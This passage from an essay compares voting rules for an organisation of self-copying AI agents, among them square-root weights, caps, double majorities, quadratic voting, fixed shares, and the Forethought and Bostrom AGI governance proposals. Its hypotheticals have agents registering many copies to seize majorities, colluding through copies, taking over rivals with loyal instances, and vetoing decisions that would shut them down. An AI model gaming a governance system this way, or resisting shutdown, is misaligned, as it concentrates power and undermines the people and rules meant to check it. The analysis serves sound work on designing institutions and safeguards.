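4. For everyone to have equal influence, a delegate's power must therefore be proportional to √*N*.

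In a group of 101 people, each person has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. In a group of 10,001, the chance is about 0.8%. The delegate of a group a hundred times as large should therefore have ten times the power.

The law is about the delegates' power, and giving them square-root votes doesn't guarantee that their power follows the same proportions. Życzkowski and Słomczyński find that power and votes nearly match in a council of *M* delegates if the quota is about 1/2 + 1/√(π*M*) of the votes. A more exact calculation for the 27 countries then in the European Union gives 61.5%. The formula is meant for large councils, and for the five agents it gives about 75%, a quota at which A and B have equal power despite their different weights.

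The recommended quota also makes proposals hard to pass. If each delegate voted by coin toss, a very large council would pass only about 16% of proposals. *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* therefore treats the quota as a political choice, in which ease of passing decisions is one of several considerations.

### Blocs and independent opinions

Penrose's law assumes that each delegate casts all of their group's votes as a bloc, following the group's majority, and that people within each group form their opinions independently.

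*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the second assumption against American and European election results and found that it doesn't fit real voters well. If people voted as if by coin toss, large electorates would nearly always split close to half and half, but real ones don't. The chance that one vote is decisive fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, not 1/√*N*. On these figures, proportional weights are basically fair, and square-root weights give people in large groups too little voting power.

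Życzkowski and Słomczyński answer this objection by arguing that correlations between voters vary from case to case and change over time, so a constitution meant to last may as well assume there are none. That is a reasonable assumption for Europe's voters but a poor one for a lineage of AI agents, whose members are likely to vote alike from the start.

Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, calculates a group's fair voting weight when its voters influence one another. If the influence is weak, the fair weight is still proportional to the square root of the group's size. Above a certain strength, it jumps to being proportional to the size itself. If voters share a bias that is weaker in larger groups, the fair weight can be proportional to the size raised to any power between a half and one.

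If an organisation follows Kirsch and weights each lineage by its expected margin, every lineage would have a reason to suppress disagreement among its members. Suppose that A and another agent each run 48 instances. If A's instances always agree and the other agent's decide independently, A gets 48 votes and the other agent gets about five and a half.

Penrose was counting people, so none of this directly justifies taking the square root of wealth or computing power. Plurality, however, makes an argument that applies to wealth. Independent voters largely cancel one another out, so 10,000 of them have about as much combined influence as one member with 100 votes. A single owner of 10,000 units should therefore get about 100 votes to have the same influence as 10,000 owners with one unit each.

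In the earlier case of a member with 3,200 votes facing 64,000 members with one vote each, square-root weights would give the large member 57 votes. It would then decide about 18% of coin-toss votes instead of practically all of them. But Plurality concedes that the rule is ideal only if no voter is internally divided and no voters coordinate. Copies of an agent that pose as unrelated voters violate the second condition.

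### Caps

A cap lets votes rise with size up to a limit. With a cap of 25, A and B have 25 votes each, C has 15, D has 5 and E has 2, for a total of 72. A's share falls from 48% to 34.7%.

The cap here leaves D and E unable to change any result, even though a cap would seem to help small members. The quota is 37 votes. Any two of A, B and C have at least 40 votes, so they can reach it without D and E. Any one of them has at most 32 votes even with D and E's support, which is too few.

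A can escape the cap by registering as two members with 24 units each, both just under the limit, and so get back all 48 of its votes. B is still capped at 25, so the total is now 95 and A has a majority, which it did not have under proportional votes. A cap can therefore be worse than no cap if only some of the large members obey it.

An organisation can also set the cap as a percentage of all votes, as Intelsat did with its 40% limit on the United States. This works best when there are many members. With a 20% limit, each of the five agents would have exactly 20% of the votes, whatever its size.

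### Mixed formulas

Another approach is to average several measures, including one on which all members are equal. The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed such a formula for a reformed United Nations in 2004:

Share of votes = (*P* + *C* + *M*)/3

*P* is a country's percentage of the total population of all members, *C* is its percentage of paid contributions to the UN budget, and *M* is its percentage of the membership, which is the same for every country. The United States would have had 9.1% of the votes, China 7.7%, Japan 7.3% and India 6.0%. In a body with about 190 members, the membership term gives each country less than 0.2 percentage points, so very small states gain little from it.

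Applying the formula to agents requires a definition of population. If population is the number of running instances, each instance needs one unit of computing power, and contributions are also proportional to computing power, then A gets (48 + 48 + 20)/3, or 38.7%, of the votes. B gets 26.7%, C 16.7%, D 10% and E 8%.

If A registered as five members, its share of the membership would rise from one fifth to five ninths, which would give it a majority of the votes. With 48 registrations it would have 62.8% of the votes. E could also gain votes through the population term. If it could run an instance on a fiftieth of a unit, as in the earlier example, it would have just over half the population and its share of the votes would triple to 24%.

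Still, averaging the three measures limits the damage, because a member that captured all of one measure would get only a third of the votes from it.

### Double majorities

An organisation can require a majority on each of two measures instead of blending them into one weight. The Council of the European Union, where governments vote on laws, has used a double majority since 2014. A proposal needs the support of 55% of the member states, and those states must have 65% of the Union's population. If no more than three states are against, the proposal passes even without 65% of the population. Three very large countries therefore need at least one more state to block a proposal.

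According to Życzkowski and Słomczyński, the largest states gain power from the population test and the smallest from the head-count, while those in between lose power. The effect is similar for the five agents if a decision needs at least three agents and at least 51 units. Of the 32 possible coalitions, 12 can pass a proposal. A has 10 of the 26 swings, or 38.5% of the power, and each of the others has 4, or 15.4%, even though B has fifteen times as many units as E.

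No agent can block a proposal alone. A can block one with any other agent, including E, since the remaining three would have at most 50 units. Without A, blocking takes three agents. C, D and E can therefore block a proposal that A and B support, but they can't pass one that A and B oppose, which they could do under the head-count rule.

Copying is less useful here than under any rule that relies on heads alone. If A registers as 48 members, it controls the head-count but still has only 48 units, so it needs B, C or D to pass anything. However, it gains a veto, because B, C, D and E together have 52 units but only four of the 52 heads. This raises its share of the power to 70%. A would need only four registrations to get the same result.

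The large member can also get a veto through the economic test. If that test required two thirds rather than a simple majority, nothing could pass without A's 48 units, however many agents were in favour. Like high quotas, double majorities make the existing rules harder to change.

Double majorities can also pass a proposal that most people oppose when each state's delegates vote as a bloc. In an example from Życzkowski and Słomczyński, a union has three states with one million people each, three with 16 million each and one with 49 million. Two thirds of the people in each small state support a proposal, along with a quarter in each medium-sized state and 25 million in the large one. The small states and the large one vote for it, so it passes a simple double majority with four of the seven states and 52 million of the 100 million people counted in favor, though 61 million oppose it. Under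 square-root weights it would get 10 of 22 votes and fail. They chose the numbers to make the point, so the example doesn't show that this happens often.

### Quadratic voting

The rules so far set how many votes a member has, but not how it should use them on the issues it cares about most. Under quadratic voting, casting *v* votes uses *v*² credits, so one vote uses 1, two use 4 and three use 9.

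Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analyse a version in which voters pay with money. Buying *v* votes costs *v*², so a voter who already has *v* votes pays about 2*v* for one more. The voter keeps buying until this price equals the benefit of winning multiplied by the chance that an extra vote changes the result. If that chance is the same for everyone, somebody who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, and the side with the greater total benefit wins. Only a quadratic price has this property. Lalley and Weyl prove that the chance differs between voters, but that the results still approach full efficiency as the electorate grows.

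Other versions replace money with a fixed budget of credits. Plurality, one of whose authors invented quadratic voting, reports that Colorado's state legislature frequently uses it to rank spending proposals. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) gives the best way to spend a budget of one token. If *u*(*j*) is how much issue *j* matters to the voter, the number of votes to cast on it is

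*v*(*j*) = *u*(*j*)/√(*u*(1)² + *u*(2)² + …).

A voter who values two issues at 4 and 3 would cast 0.8 and 0.6 votes on them, using 0.64 and 0.36 tokens. A voter who values them at 4,000 and 3,000 would cast the same votes. With fixed budgets, the system measures how much a voter cares about one issue compared with others, but not how much one voter cares compared with another.

Quadratic voting doesn't settle how to divide votes among agents, because the organisation still has to decide how many credits each agent gets. If each gets the same number and spends them all on one issue, the result is a head-count. If each gets one credit per unit of computing power, the result is square-root voting, with 6.9 votes for A and 1.4 for E.

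Unequal budgets also distort what the votes measure. If a proposal would shut E down, E could spend both of its units opposing it and get 1.41 votes. A could outvote E with 2.1 units, about 4% of what A owns, even if A only mildly preferred the proposal.

Collusion is the other main weakness of quadratic voting, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes it as the most concerning. Ten votes cost one voter 100 credits, but ten voters can cast one vote each for 10 credits in total. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) makes the same point about secret deals and coercion, which let people obtain votes at a price that rises only in proportion to the number of votes.

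Voters can gain by colluding even when they favour different projects. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a programme in which Optimism, a blockchain network, rewards projects for past work. Suppose two voters with 100 credits each favour different projects. Acting alone, each can give their project 10 votes. If both instead spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets 7.07 votes from each voter, or 14.1 in total. This raises each project's votes by a factor of √2, the same gain a voter would get by splitting their credits between two accounts, although voters in this programme can't divide their tokens among many accounts.

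*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* says that collusion in voting appears impossible to prevent, and likens it to forming a political party. But people who collude have to find partners, trust them and hold the deal together. A's copies could collude without doing any of this, so identity checks that only confirmed they were separate agents would do nothing to protect a quadratic vote.

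### Shares fixed in advance

All these rules let votes change as members grow or multiply. An organisation could instead fix each member's share of the votes when it starts.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, recommend this for a group of countries that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. They think the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. Populations could also grow very quickly then, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot childcare. If each person had one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize power.

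One vote per country would prevent that, but MacAskill and Hadshar object that about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They therefore prefer votes that are weighted and fixed, though they say they hold this view weakly.

If the five agents froze their votes at 48, 30, 15, 5 and 2, A would gain nothing by registering as 48 members, because they would have to share its 48 votes. It would also gain nothing by buying more hardware, since it would still have 48 of the 100 votes if it held 53 of 105 units. This is the only rule considered here that prevents an agent from gaining votes either by copying itself or by growing.

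However, fixed shares go out of date. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed votes could end up badly out of proportion to population, and they want any such arrangement to be temporary. Among agents, this mismatch could develop within months. If E grew to 200 units, it would be by far the largest member but still have 2 votes. Members would also have a strong reason to inflate their size just before the votes were fixed, and existing members would have to give up votes whenever a new one joined.

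A reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, raised a different objection in reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, which is that fixing each country's share does nothing about factions inside the country. A faction that can win national elections by multiplying fastest also gets the country's votes in the project. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with compatriots who think differently, so one movement might do this in several countries at once.

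The same could happen inside an agent whose instances choose its vote by majority. If A took over D by adding copies loyal to A, it would control 53 of the 100 votes, though the official shares would not change.

### Forethought's proposed shares

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives figures for a proposed "Intelsat for AGI", in which votes are allocated by equity and a treaty sets most of the equity in advance.

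| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population | 10% |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% |

The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Companies could invest and share the profits, but would have no votes. To be in good standing, a country must not attack the project's members or train very large AI models without the project's permission.

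Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States could reach alone. Forethought defends this on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the most likely alternative is American domination without any partners. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from other holders, nearly all that the other founders have.

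That limit is weaker than it looks, because some of the equity would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, the American 52% would be 67.5% of the remaining 77%. The United States would then meet the requirement alone, if the rule means two thirds of the votes that members can cast. It would still need the agreement of five other founders, but the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix includes only the vote share. The appendix also lists treaty amendments among the major decisions, so the omission could matter a great deal.

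The proposal is tentative, and its author is sure that many of the details are wrong. The arrangement would expire, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Votes for whoever invests

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and that people, funds and governments worldwide be encouraged to buy shares. Investors would vote in proportion to their shares, so a shareholder would gain nothing by splitting into several. The government of the country where a company is based could still block products it considered unsafe.

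Bostrom suggests several possible classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. He gives these numbers only as an illustration, but under such a rule votes could be far out of proportion to money. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He also mentions a possible ceiling of 20% of the shares for any one country. A country might get around this by buying through companies registered elsewhere, just as A escapes a cap by splitting in two.

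The rich would have most of the say under this proposal, and Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. But he compares it with what he considers a realistic alternative, an AGI project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and about 0.96 for the US project, even if all Americans had equal stakes, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

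This is a good argument against calling a national project more representative, but it doesn't show that shareholder voting is fair. It also depends on a comparison in which everyone outside the United States counts as having nothing. Forethought's proposal is harder to place on the same scale because its votes belong to governments. An investor could put in billions and have no vote under that plan, while a government that didn't buy shares would have no vote under Bostrom's.

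Both proposals divide votes on an AI project among the states or investors who would own or oversee it, not among AI agents. Their rules could be applied to an organisation of agents only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on splitting, because a country, unlike an agent, can't divide itself in two before a meeting.

### Protections that leave the weights alone

Much of the danger in any voting rule comes from what a majority can do with its votes. An organisation can reduce that danger without changing the weight of anyone's vote.

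The organisation can give members rights that no vote can remove. If nobody may delete an agent, read its memory or stop it from leaving, E has less to fear from having 2 votes in 100. Copying does little to undermine these rights, because protecting 48 members from deletion costs the organisation little more than protecting one, provided they pay for their own hardware. But copying would undermine a right to resources. If the organisation guaranteed every member one unit of computing power, A could claim 48 units by registering 48 copies.

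It can also let a member veto decisions that threaten its survival. E could then block a rent increase of two units, even though the others outvote it by 98 to 2. Someone independent would have to check such claims, or E could threaten a veto whenever it wanted a concession. Exempting E from the increase would be safer than cancelling the increase for everyone. Even then, A could register as 48 one-unit members, each of which could truthfully say it couldn't afford two more units. Survival vetoes therefore need identity checks almost as much as head-counts do.

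A third kind of protection limits what the organisation may decide. Suppose A and D use their 53 votes to tax B, C and E, who together hold 47 units. With no limit, A and D could take everything. If the rules cap the tax at 5% a year, they can take 2.35 units in the first year. B, C and E would still lose about 40% of their holdings over ten years, so the limit mainly gives them time to leave.

All of these schemes depend on rules that the largest member can't rewrite. Forethought's treaty would promise outsiders that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But members could amend the treaty, so the strength of these promises depends on how hard the rules make it to amend.

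Forethought and Bostrom back up the written rules with physical safeguards. In Forethought's plan, half the computing power is outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country have switches that can shut down the data centres. The AI's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are encrypted and divided among the founders, and two thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Bostrom would also spread data centres across several countries, to make it harder for a government to seize the company.

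Divided keys are particularly useful among agents that can copy themselves. If any four of five key holders can unlock the shared hardware, any two can block access by refusing. A thousand copies of A would all hold the same piece of the key, so copying wouldn't get A any closer to the four pieces it needs. Stealing another holder's piece would, so the group needs to keep the pieces secure rather than work out how many members it has.

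### How the rules compare

The figures below are A's share of the votes, first when every agent registers once, then when A alone registers as 48 one-unit members that vote together. "Copying" means running more instances without registering them as members.

| Rule | Copying | Splitting: A's share before and after | Concentration | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent | No gain | 20%, then 92% | Size brings no votes unless members split | Essential |
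| Votes in proportion to units | No gain | 48%, then 48% | A large enough member rules alone | Not needed for counting votes |
| Square-root votes | No gain | 35%, then 79% | Reduces the largest member's share | Essential |
| Cap of 25 votes | No gain | 35%, then 51% | Limits large members, but can leave small ones powerless | Essential |
| Schwartzberg's average | Gains votes if instances count as population | 39%, then 63% | Reduces the largest member's share | Needed for members and instances |
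| Double majority | No gain | 20% of heads and 48% of units, then 92% and 48% | Nobody with under half the units can pass a decision alone | Needed to prevent a veto by copying |
| Quadratic voting with equal credits | No gain | 20%, then 92% | Size brings no votes unless members split or collude | Essential, and can't stop collusion |
| Fixed shares | Gains only inside a member that counts its own instances | 48%, then 48% | Preserves whatever inequality existed at the start | Needed when setting the shares |
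| Rights, survival vetoes and limits | Gains if instances have a right to resources | Votes don't change | Restricts what large members can do | Needed for vetoes and rights to resources |
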